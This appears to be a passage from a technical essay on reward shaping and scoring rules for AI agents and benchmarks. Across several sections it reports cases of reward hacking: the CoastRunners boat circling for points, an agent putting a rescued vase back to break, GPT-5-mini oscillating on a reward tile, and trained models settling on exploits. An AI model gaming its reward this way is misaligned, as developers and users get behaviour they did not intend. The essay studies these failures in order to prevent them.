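Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. A point earned $t$ steps from now counts as $\gamma^t$ points. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, and the extra reward is the change in potential.

Over a whole run without discounting, these extra rewards largely cancel. The agent gains $\Phi(s_1)$ when it enters state $s_1$ and loses the same amount when it leaves. The same happens at every state in between, which leaves only the two ends of the run:

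$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, turns this into a simple test for undiscounted rewards: the extra reward around any loop must add up to zero. His example of a reward that fails gives a football robot a point each time it touches the ball, so the robot can "vibrate" against the ball to collect points without ever trying to score.

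Now let the potential be the goal check itself, 1 in a goal state and 0 elsewhere. The agent earns 1 point for each entry and pays 1 point for each exit, and its total is

$$g(s_T) - g(s_0)$$

Run A earns 1 and run B earns 0, the same as when only the last state counts, but here the agent gets feedback on each entry and exit as it happens. If Bluetooth is already on at the start, an agent that leaves it on earns 0 and one that turns it off and leaves it off earns −1, so the reward still ranks them correctly.

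The same idea works for goals with several parts. A developer training a coding agent could use the share of tests that pass as the potential. The agent would gain points for fixing a test and lose the same number for breaking it, so its total would be the share passing at the end minus the share passing at the start.

If rewards are discounted, the developer has to include $\gamma$ in the formula. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent gains 1 point for each entry to the goal and loses 1 for each exit. Each penalty comes a step after the reward it should cancel, so it counts for less, and run B totals about 0.34 points even though it ends outside the goal. Under the correct formula, the agent gains 0.9 for an entry and loses 1 for an exit, and run B totals zero.

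### Why shaping cannot replace the goal reward

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, then after shaping it becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted amount depends only on the state, so every action in that state loses the same amount and the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment.

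The proof needs one more condition when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if an episode earns a total of $U$ without shaping, then with shaping it earns

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential depends on where the agent ends up, so it can change which policy is best. In one example, the agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. For any $\gamma$ above about 0.1, shaping gives the state with no reward the higher return.

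The solution is to set the potential of an episode's last state to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes episodes that end because they run out of steps. The same state can keep its usual potential whenever the agent only passes through it.

This condition removes the shaping reward for finishing in the goal. If the potential is the goal check, run A gains 1 point on entering the goal and loses it when the episode ends, so both runs get a total of 0 from shaping. Müller and Kudenko point out that the incentive to finish in a goal state has to come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it.

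That may seem to contradict the earlier result, in which entry payments and exit charges gave run A 1 point and run B none. The two agree once the goal reward is written separately. Suppose the developer pays 1 point for ending in the goal and adds shaping with a final potential of zero. At the last step, without discounting, the agent receives

$$\underbrace{g(s_T)}_{\text{goal reward}} + \underbrace{0 - g(s_{T-1})}_{\text{shaping}} = g(s_T) - g(s_{T-1})$$

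The entry-and-exit reward gives the same amount, and the earlier steps match too. The entry-and-exit reward is therefore an end-state reward with valid shaping already added. A developer who sets the final potential to zero without adding a goal reward will train an agent that has no reason to finish in the goal.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly the agent learns it. Müller and Kudenko tested shaping on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each position as the potential, which is the best guidance a potential can give. When the agent's initial estimates of its future reward were all 1 or all −1, it did not settle on a good route within 100,000 training steps. With initial estimates of 0.01, it learned quickly and reliably.

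### Agents that learned to leave the goal

In the best-known case, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains the result as reward shaping that was not potential-based. The game awarded points for each hit and never subtracted them, so hitting targets repeatedly was worth more than finishing the race.

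An agent may also abandon its goal because of a penalty meant to make it safer. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a simulated conveyor belt that would otherwise break it at the far end. To discourage side effects, Krakovna and colleagues subtracted a penalty at every step for differences between the current state and a *baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted.

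In the baseline, the vase breaks, so an agent that saved the vase kept receiving a penalty for as long as it stayed intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent learned to take the vase off the belt, collect the 50 points and put the vase back to break. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is rescuing the vase and then destroying it, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 and agents with those penalties scored 0.

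Rewarding the first entry gave the agent no reason to keep the vase safe afterward, and the penalty gave it a reason to put the vase back in danger. Krakovna and colleagues solved this by changing the baseline to the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. All the penalties they tried worked well on this task with the new baseline.

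However, this baseline removes the incentive for all undoing, including useful undoing such as closing a gate that the agent opened on its way through. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests changing the task reward instead, by giving the agent 1 point in each state where the vase is intact or off the belt. The agent would then lose future reward by putting the vase back, as long as the reward per step is larger than the penalty.

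The bicycle, boat and vase examples are older cases involving small agents, each trained on a single simulated task. They are still useful because rewards add up the same way for any kind of agent. There are still few direct cases involving language-model agents, and the clearest recent one is less conclusive than it looks.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of small grid games. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a circuit, but it is rewarded for stepping onto certain arrow tiles. They recorded both this visible reward and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. After step 36 of one run, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept moving onto an arrow tile and back again, even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

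| Model in Boat Race | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |

The model that completed laps earned more visible reward and a better hidden score. So GPT-5-mini's loop was a poor strategy even for earning visible reward, unlike the boat's circles in CoastRunners. The developers had not trained GPT-5-mini on this game, and the prompt did not state the goal. The loop may be a habit like OS-Atlas-7B-Pro's repeated toggle presses. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal helped it considerably, so missing instructions were at least part of the problem for that model.

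Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward in some of the games. Training raised that reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned some reward, and they settled on it before discovering the intended one. Prompting them to explore and giving them finer-grained feedback did not solve this. The result supports checking the reward for flaws before training, since a capable model may settle early on a strategy that exploits one.

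### Ending the episode at success

Grześ describes it as common practice to end each training episode when the agent first enters the goal, which prevents repeated rewards. Runs A and B would both end at step 1 with 1 point, before the agent could leave and re-enter.

The agent would also have no chance to practise staying at the goal, because its training never includes a state that follows success. Its behaviour in those states depends on what it learned elsewhere. An agent trained to press toggles might well press the Bluetooth toggle again and undo the change. This weakness appears only after training, if the person using the agent has no goal check to end the run.

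A developer can end each training episode after a random number of steps and reward the agent only for the last state. If the ten-step episode were equally likely to end after any step, run A would average 1 point and run B 0.5. Staying in the goal becomes the best strategy, because the agent can't time its return for the final step.

Ending at success causes another problem when the agent earns rewards along the way, because reaching the goal cuts off that income. Suppose the agent is one step from a goal worth $B$ points and can earn $r$ points by waiting for a step. Waiting is better if

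$$r + \gamma B > B, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad r > (1-\gamma)B$$

With a goal worth 10 points and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of more than 0.1 points per step trains the agent to delay. Without discounting, any positive reward per step does, at least until the step budget is about to run out. In Pacman, the agent received 1 point per step for surviving and 10 for winning, so waiting would give a higher return than winning immediately at any discount factor above 0.9 if the agent could keep away from the ghost. This fits the dodging that Zhai and colleagues observed, although the agent's win rate was still rising when training ended.

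A developer might instead penalize each step to make the agent hurry. That works only if reaching the goal earns more reward than other ways of ending the episode. Müller and Kudenko consider tasks in which every step has the same reward and reaching the goal earns no bonus. If that reward is negative, the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as it can. If crashing also ends the episode, a quick crash would earn more reward than a slow trip to the goal.

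Early ending is harmless when nothing can undo the success. Lin and colleagues use it with a reward that counts successes:

$$R = \sum_t \mathbf{1}\{s_t \text{ is a goal state}\}$$

On its own, this formula would give run A 10 points and run B 5. But Lin and colleagues end each episode when the model reaches a goal state, so it can't leave and re-enter the goal within an episode. The model gets three episodes on each task, so it can earn at most 3 points. It can see the record of earlier episodes, which lets it use a failed attempt to do better on the next one.

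Researchers trained Qwen3 models on games such as Minesweeper and Wordle and ignored the games' intermediate rewards, in part to prevent reward hacking. On two unseen games, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind, the 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A solved Wordle puzzle stays solved, so ending the episode there doesn't change the result.

### Paying only for the run the agent hands in

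An agent that works without supervision has to learn when to stop as well as how to reach the goal. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, give a construction that makes the whole reward depend on stopping:

1. Add a stop action to the actions the agent can take.
2. Add a marker called "done" to the state, which is false at the start.
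3. Let the stop action change nothing except to make "done" true.
4. Allow no further actions once "done" is true.
5. Change every reward condition $\varphi$ to "done and $\varphi$".

If condition $\varphi_i$ is worth $r_i$ points, a finished run earns

$$\sum_{i\,:\,\text{the run satisfies } \varphi_i} r_i$$

The agent gets no credit for conditions it met earlier if they no longer hold at the end. If Bluetooth and an alarm are worth 1 point each, it earns 2 only if both are on when it stops.

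In the ten-step example, neither run earns anything because neither agent stops. The agent in run A would earn 1 point by stopping at any time after step 1. The agent in run B would earn 1 point only by stopping right after an odd-numbered press. Discounting, or a small penalty per step, gives the agent a reason to stop promptly instead of waiting in the goal.

The conditions for reward can describe the whole run, not just its last state. Brafman and colleagues write them in a temporal logic that can express rules like "every time the robot opens a door, it closes it immediately afterwards". A small automaton tracks how much of the condition the run has satisfied, and the developer adds the automaton's state to what the agent observes. Ordinary learning methods then work because the reward depends only on this enlarged state.

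This makes it easy to write a reward that looks reasonable but isn't. One of the paper's example formulas gives a reward in every state from the first success onwards, whether or not the goal still holds. If the developer used it as the reward at each step, runs A and B would both earn 10 points. Another formula rewards reaching the goal only if the goal has not held during the last $k$ steps. With $k = 2$, run B earns 1 point instead of 5. But an agent that reaches the goal at steps 1, 4, 7 and 10 and stays away from it in between earns 4, so the waiting period slows the exploit without removing it.

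Rewarding the agent only when it stops makes feedback sparse. Brafman and colleagues note that the reward comes as a "surprise" when the agent chooses to stop, and they suggest using the automaton to give earlier signals. Potential-based shaping can do this safely if the potential is zero after the stop. The agent would gain a point on entering the goal and lose it on leaving. If it stopped in the goal, it would also lose the point but receive the final reward.

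The construction doesn't penalize stopping too early, so an agent that has nearly used up its budget may as well stop and hope it has reached the goal. A penalty for stopping in the wrong state would discourage this, just as a penalty discourages false reports. The developer also needs a goal check based on what the agent can find out, unlike the hidden tests used to train coding agents to stop.

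### Rewarding a goal that has to last

A stop action suits tasks that end, but an agent that keeps a server running has no natural moment to stop. The obvious reward for such an agent, 1 point for each step in the goal, can fail under ordinary discounting. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) shows this with a choice between two actions in a task where the agent must keep returning to a good state forever. The safe action always succeeds but returns to the good state only every second step. The risky action leads with probability $\alpha$ to a good state that recurs at every step, and otherwise to permanent failure.

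With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the expected rewards are

$$\text{safe: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50.3 \qquad\qquad \text{risky: } \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma} = 60$$

The agent chooses the risky action even though it fails 40% of the time and the safe action never fails, because visiting the good state more often outweighs the risk of losing it permanently.

*Eventual discounting* removes this preference by discounting only at steps spent in a good state. The first visit is worth 1 point, the second $\gamma$ and the third $\gamma^2$, no matter how much time passes between them. The safe action is now worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ points, while the risky one is still worth 60.

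For a goal the agent must reach and then keep, Voloshin and colleagues use an automaton with three states: waiting, committed and failed. The agent starts in the waiting state and decides when to commit. After that, it earns reward only while the goal holds. Leaving the goal even once moves it permanently to the failed state, so returning to the goal no longer earns reward. If the agents in the ten-step example commit at step 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, run A earns about 6.5 points and run B earns 1. Committing resembles a stop action, except that the agent must keep acting to maintain the goal.

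They prove that the best policy under this reward comes close to the highest possible chance of meeting the goal. The shortfall is at most

$$2\,\log(1/\gamma) \times O$$

where $O$ is the average number of paid visits in runs that eventually fail, taken for the policy where that average is highest. If $O$ is 5, the shortfall is at most about 10 percentage points with $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 1 point with $\gamma = 0.999$. If some policy can keep a service healthy for an average of 1,000 steps before it fails, the bound is useless at either value. The developer would need a $\gamma$ much closer to 1, which makes learning harder.

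The bound also doesn't cover how much practice the agent needs to find that policy, so the limits on learning goals with no deadline still apply. To get more from each run, Voloshin and colleagues reuse it with different automaton states. If the agent reached the goal and stayed there without committing, the algorithm can also learn from the same run as if the agent had committed. This works because the developer knows the automaton completely, even when the environment is unknown.

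## Choosing the rule for a given task

Success at end should be the default for work that somebody will use, because the user gets whatever the agent leaves behind. But it gives the wrong result for some tasks. Proof that a security flaw exists remains valid whatever the agent does next, and a dangerous action may cause harm even if the agent reverses it. A time limit can also stop an agent while its work is temporarily broken.

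### Flaws and records

*CyberGym* (2025) asks agents to reproduce known security flaws. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the program's code from before the patch, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The input passes if it crashes the old version but not the patched one. An agent that finds such an input has demonstrated the flaw, even if the inputs it tries afterward fail. Scoring only the last input would then record a failure, although a real attacker would already have succeeded.

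End-state scoring can avoid this if the agent saves its evidence. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), agents search a program for flaws and save each working input in its own directory. After the session, a verifier reruns all the inputs and counts only those that trigger a flaw. The agent still gets credit for an early discovery, and the evaluator has evidence that anyone can check.

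*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) scores only the input the agent declares as its final answer, though the agent can test as many as it likes on the vulnerable version. The agent never sees the patched version, so it can't check whether a crash comes from the described flaw or another one. If every tested input counted, more guesses would raise its score, just as extra steps do when an agent only has to reach a goal once. Counting every input is reasonable to measure whether the agent can produce an exploit within a set number of tries, but the stricter rule also tests whether it knows which input to rely on.

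A single success is convincing only if the agent can't fake it. *PoC-Gym* (2026) therefore separates exploits that pass its checks during the run from those that reach the known vulnerable code when checked afterwards. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), the agent gets credit only if it retrieves a secret and human auditors confirm from the record of the run that it did so by exploiting the flaw.

Repairing the same flaw calls for success at end, because a working patch that the agent later overwrites no longer protects the system. In the patching task of *BountyBench* (2025), the evaluator restarts the system with the agent's changes, checks that its normal functions still work and runs a known exploit again. The patch passes only if the exploit fails.

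A mathematical record, like a demonstrated flaw, only has to be reached once. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents raised the best known lower bound in 11 dimensions from 593 to 604. A later, worse submission can't invalidate the arrangement of 604 spheres. The arrangement does have to be exact, however. At 594 spheres, the agents first reduced the measured overlap to about $10^{-50}$, then adjusted the positions to remove it completely.

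### Reaching a dangerous state

Success once is most justified when the evaluator wants to know whether an agent can reach a dangerous state at all. For example, a test may check whether an office agent will open a confidential medical file. If the agent opens the file, reads it and closes it, the final state may match the starting state, but the breach has happened. Scoring the danger by success once is the same as requiring that it be absent at every step, which is the strict rule for preservation goals.

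The final state still shows whether the danger continued. An agent that makes a file public and leaves it that way has usually done more harm than one that corrects the mistake within a second. The evaluator should report that difference but fail both runs.

As with durability tests, a clean result doesn't rule out rare failures. If the agent never reaches the dangerous state in 100 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per attempt. A faulty check is also more likely to raise a false alarm when it runs at every step, so the evaluator should confirm each alarm from the record of the run.

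### Diagnosis and interrupted runs

Success once also helps a developer see what to fix, because it separates agents that never reach the goal from those that reach it and then lose it. This is a reason to publish it alongside the main score, but not to use it as the main score.

Success at end can seem unfair when an agent runs out of time. Suppose a coding agent has a working program after 50 minutes, starts reorganising it at 55 and reaches the time limit at 60 with half the files changed. Success at end gives it the same score as an agent that never had a working program. That seems harsh if the limit exists only to save the evaluator money. Success once would credit the agent for its working program, but it would also ignore a real fault by crediting an agent that broke its program hours before the limit.

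A better solution is to let the agent submit versions as it works and to grade the last one. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) does this for 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Later edits can't damage a submitted version, so an agent can submit its working version before trying something risky.

Some agents are interrupted far more often than others. When Cole and colleagues cut the limits to 1/128 of their normal length, 90% of GPT-6 Astra's runs hit the limit, compared with 1% of Claude Opus 5.5's. They graded these runs on the last state. Astra still scored higher, 8.1% to 2.3%, so working up to the limit doesn't necessarily ruin the result. At the normal limits, only 7% of all runs were cut off before submitting.

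The stated limit can also change the behaviour of an agent that finishes well before reaching it. Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design when it was told it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the shorter limit, it often stopped after about an hour. Evaluators should therefore publish both the limit the agent was told and the share of runs that reached it.

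Some evaluators let the agent choose which version to submit. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), where agents build benchmarks, the agent gets a final turn to restore an earlier version or combine several. The evaluator grades whatever is in the main folder and doesn't look for a better version elsewhere. The final turn happens only if enough time remains, so an agent that uses its whole budget can't choose. Reserving time for this turn at the start would prevent the problem.

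### When the best result so far may count

Some tasks have no finishing line. An agent packing shapes into a rectangle can always look for a tighter arrangement, and its score is a number rather than a pass or fail. If version $i$ scores $s_i$ and the agent had used $b_i$ tokens by then, its best score within a budget of $b$ tokens is

$$S(b) = \max\{s_i : b_i \le b\}$$

For graded results, the equivalent of success once is the best score so far. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to follow agents through sessions of up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems. The agent can ask a judge for a score at any time. The judge also grades the version left in the workspace at the end, so the prompt tells the agent to keep its best version there. The difference between the best score and the final score is the graded equivalent of lost success.

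| | Liu and colleagues' tests | OWE-Bench | EinsteinArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can check while working | The judge's own score | Provided cases, but not the hidden ones | The published scoring program |
| Which version counts | The best submitted; the final workspace gets a separate grade | The last submitted | The agent's best ever |
| Who chooses it | The judge | The agent | The leaderboard |

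Scoring an agent on its best version is fair if the user would also pick that version. Someone who wants a tight packing can save every arrangement, measure each one exactly and use the best. They can't do this with an aircraft design for conditions nobody has tested yet, because they have no measurement that would identify the best version. The agent has to choose one, so the score should reflect that choice.

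Even when the best version should count, a rising score doesn't show that the agent is learning. Liu and colleagues compare agents with a system that makes separate attempts and keeps the best. If all attempts are equally likely to be the best, a group of $n$ beats a separate group of $m$ with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

Ten attempts therefore beat one about 91% of the time, although the system learns nothing between attempts. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 points. Several of the four agents that Liu and colleagues tested improved faster than that early in their sessions. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than that, so beyond some point it would have been better to spend tokens on fresh attempts than on continuing the same session.

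EinsteinArena, a public leaderboard, shows each agent's best solution to a problem and doesn't store submissions that fail to improve on it. The stored solutions are enough to establish a record, but they don't show how often an agent succeeds. To take first place, a submission must beat the leader by a minimum margin, which Bianchi and colleagues set for each problem so that rounding differences and trivial changes don't produce a new leader.

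### How much agents lose by choosing for themselves

Grading the last submission would lower scores considerably if agents often replaced a good submission with a worse one. To measure this, Cole and colleagues graded every earlier submission in runs with at least two different submissions, and compared the best with the last. On average, the last submission scored 0.018 below the best on a reward scale where 1 is the estimated ceiling for the task (95% interval 0.015 to 0.022).

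Some of that loss is noise in the grading. If a grader gives slightly different scores to equally good designs, the best score in a run will usually be higher than the last one by luck alone. On the concrete-building and computer-aided design (CAD) tasks, most of the loss was noise of this kind, and about 0.003 remained after Cole and colleagues adjusted for it. The loss was 0.026 on a task about arranging a program's functions in memory, where the grader is exact, so those agents did replace better versions with worse ones. The loss was largest on aircraft design, at 0.047, where some agents kept working past their best design.

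In a separate test on 576 runs, Cole and colleagues used an automatic rule that picked the version with the best score on the provided cases instead of the agent's last version. This changed the hidden score by −0.0008, which is indistinguishable from zero. On these tasks, grading the last submission barely lowers agents' scores and lets them choose which version to submit, as they would in real use.

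Agents that work in groups can lose much more. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested agents on machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench. The table shows the average percentage of human entries each system beat, first with the submission that scored best in the agents' own tests, then with the one that scored best on the hidden test.

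| System | Chosen by the agents' own tests | Best in hindsight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three separate agents | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three agents exchanging messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Scoring only the best submission, identified in hindsight, makes the agents exchanging messages look almost as good as the single agent. This hides a weakness, because a user who had to rely on the agents' own tests would get a clearly worse result from them than from the single agent.

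### Why the best of several noisy scores is too high

Suppose an agent submits the same program ten times to a grader whose scores vary at random. The program doesn't improve, but the highest of the ten scores will almost certainly be above its true average. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected highest score of $n$ is

$$\mu + \sigma\, n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

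where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $x$.

| Number of equal attempts | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | The mean |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations above the mean |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If ten programs each have a true score of 60, and measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of the ten scores averages about 66.2. Grading the winning program again would give 60 on average. Choosing the winner with one set of scores and reporting its performance from a new set therefore removes the bias.

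When the attempts differ and the grader is exact, the attempt with the highest score is in fact the best one, but its score doesn't show what a user can expect from a single attempt. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% over eight attempts at each OWE-Bench task, while its best attempt at each task averaged 68.3%. *ScienceFlow* (2026) separates the two measures well on MLE-bench. It lists the 54 of 75 tasks on which at least one of three runs won a medal, but calls this result descriptive and reports the medal rate per run separately.

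### Choosing on a visible score, grading on a hidden one

An agent needs a score to guide its search, but using a score this way makes it less trustworthy as a final grade. Cole and colleagues could compare scores on the provided and hidden cases for 21 OWE-Bench tasks, and finished work scored 18 points higher on the provided cases. Gemini 4 Argon's gap was 35 points, and grading on the provided cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth.

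A visible score can still be useful for choosing among attempts. On those 21 tasks, a random attempt averaged 25.8 points on the hidden cases. Choosing the best of eight attempts by the visible score raised the average to 32.2, and choosing by the hidden score itself would have raised it to 38.0. Using the visible score therefore achieved about half of the possible gain, even though it greatly overstated the quality of the chosen attempt.

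*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) separates these roles more completely. It uses 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to score candidates during the search and 10% to choose the final one, then grades that candidate on a separate test set. A program outside the agents' control calculates the search score, and the agents see the score but not the answers used to calculate it.

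With this arrangement, their system beat 71.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. When agents reported their own scores, the figures were 56.8% and 56.3%, so two more days brought no improvement. Choosing the winner on the search data worked almost as well as using the separate 10%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from scoring every candidate in the same reliable way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the problem to noise and faulty scoring. In some runs, a bug produced a perfect score, and no later candidate could beat it. Earlier researchers had blamed overfitting, in which agents tailor their solutions to the data they are scored on.

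A hidden score also stops being an independent measure once an evaluator uses it to choose between agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a research agent uses a visible score to improve its solution to a task, and the solution it returns receives a hidden score. A second agent rewrites the research agent and keeps a new version only if its hidden score beats the previous best. A worse version can therefore replace a better one because of a single lucky score, and all later rewrites build on it. Because they had used the hidden score to choose among 100 versions, Srikanth and colleagues tested the chosen agents on four other benchmarks that they had not used for selection.

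### The decisions in order

An evaluator can settle most scoring disputes in advance by making the following decisions in order, since later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, the evaluator can't decide when a hold window begins before deciding what ends the episode.

1. Split the instruction into states, events and things to preserve. Check states at the end, and count events over the whole run. Check preserved things at the end if the agent can fully repair a mistake, and at every step if it can't. For a search task, decide whether the best version counts or the last one submitted.
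2. Decide who stops the run. If the agent will work unattended, require it to stop by itself. If a person will watch and end the run, the evaluator can do the same.
3. Choose the hold window by asking what could undo the result. A saved document may need no window, while a repaired server needs realistic traffic and a restart.
4. Write down which other changes the agent may make, before looking at any runs. Otherwise it is tempting to excuse whatever a favoured agent happened to do.
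5. Decide what happens at the time limit. If the deadline is part of the job, grade what exists when it arrives. If it only saves money, grade the last submitted version and report how many runs it cut short. In both cases, let actions already in progress finish before reading the state.
6. Choose what to publish beside the main score. Success once from the same runs shows how much the agents lost, provided the runs continued past the first success. Timeouts, unwanted changes and the number of attempts each need their own figure.

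Before testing any agents, the evaluator should try the rule on a few scripted runs, including a correct solution, a run that does nothing, one that reaches the goal and then undoes it, and one that triggers a required event twice. If either of the last two passes, the rule isn't measuring what the evaluator intended.

### Moving a meeting

Suppose a user tells an office agent to move Monday's team meeting to Tuesday at 10:00 and notify the attendees once. The user won't be watching, so the agent has to stop by itself.

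When an agent has to move a meeting and notify the attendees, the meeting time is a state. The calendar exists both on the user's laptop and on a server, so synchronisation could undo the change. The evaluator checks the entry when the agent stops and again after the two copies have synchronised. The notice is an event, so the evaluator counts the messages giving the new time that each attendee receives, including any still waiting to be sent when the agent stops. The calendar's automatic notices are off, so every message comes from the agent. The user's other entries must be the same at the end as at the start.

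Let $c(s)$ be 1 if the meeting is on Tuesday at 10:00 in state $s$, and $n_a$ the number of notices that attendee $a$ receives. Let $p$ be 1 if the other entries are unchanged after synchronisation. For a run that the agent has stopped, the score is

$$c(s_T) \times c(s_{\text{sync}}) \times \mathbf{1}\{n_a = 1 \text{ for every attendee } a\} \times p$$

Here are three invented runs. In run 1, the agent changes the meeting on the laptop, ignores a warning that the server hasn't accepted the change, sends one notice and stops. Synchronisation then restores the Monday time. In run 2, the agent moves the meeting correctly and sends the notice, but doesn't see it in the sent folder and sends it again. In run 3, the agent first moves the budget review by mistake and puts it back. It then moves the right meeting, sends one notice and stops.

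| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting on Tuesday at 10:00 when the agent stops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Still there after synchronisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notices per attendee | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Other entries unchanged at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Success once** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Success at end, before synchronisation** | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **The chosen rule** | Fail | Fail | Pass |
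| **The chosen rule, with no other entry changed at any step** | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The same three runs score 100%, 67%, 33% or 0%, depending on the rule. Run 2 passes under success once because everything was right after the first notice, but it fails under success at end because the second notice can't be unsent. A weaker check that tested only whether a notice existed would have passed run 2 under the first three rules.

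Run 1 leaves the user worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The attendees expect a meeting on Tuesday while the calendar shows Monday, and sending a correction would break the instruction to tell them once. The agent could have avoided this by checking the server before sending the notice.

Whether run 3 should pass depends on who could see that the agent had moved the budget review. In a private calendar, moving it back repairs the mistake completely. If the calendar is shared, a colleague may have seen the wrong time and changed their plans, so the stricter rule would be better. The evaluator should decide which rule applies when listing the permitted changes, and report the repaired mistake even if the run passes.
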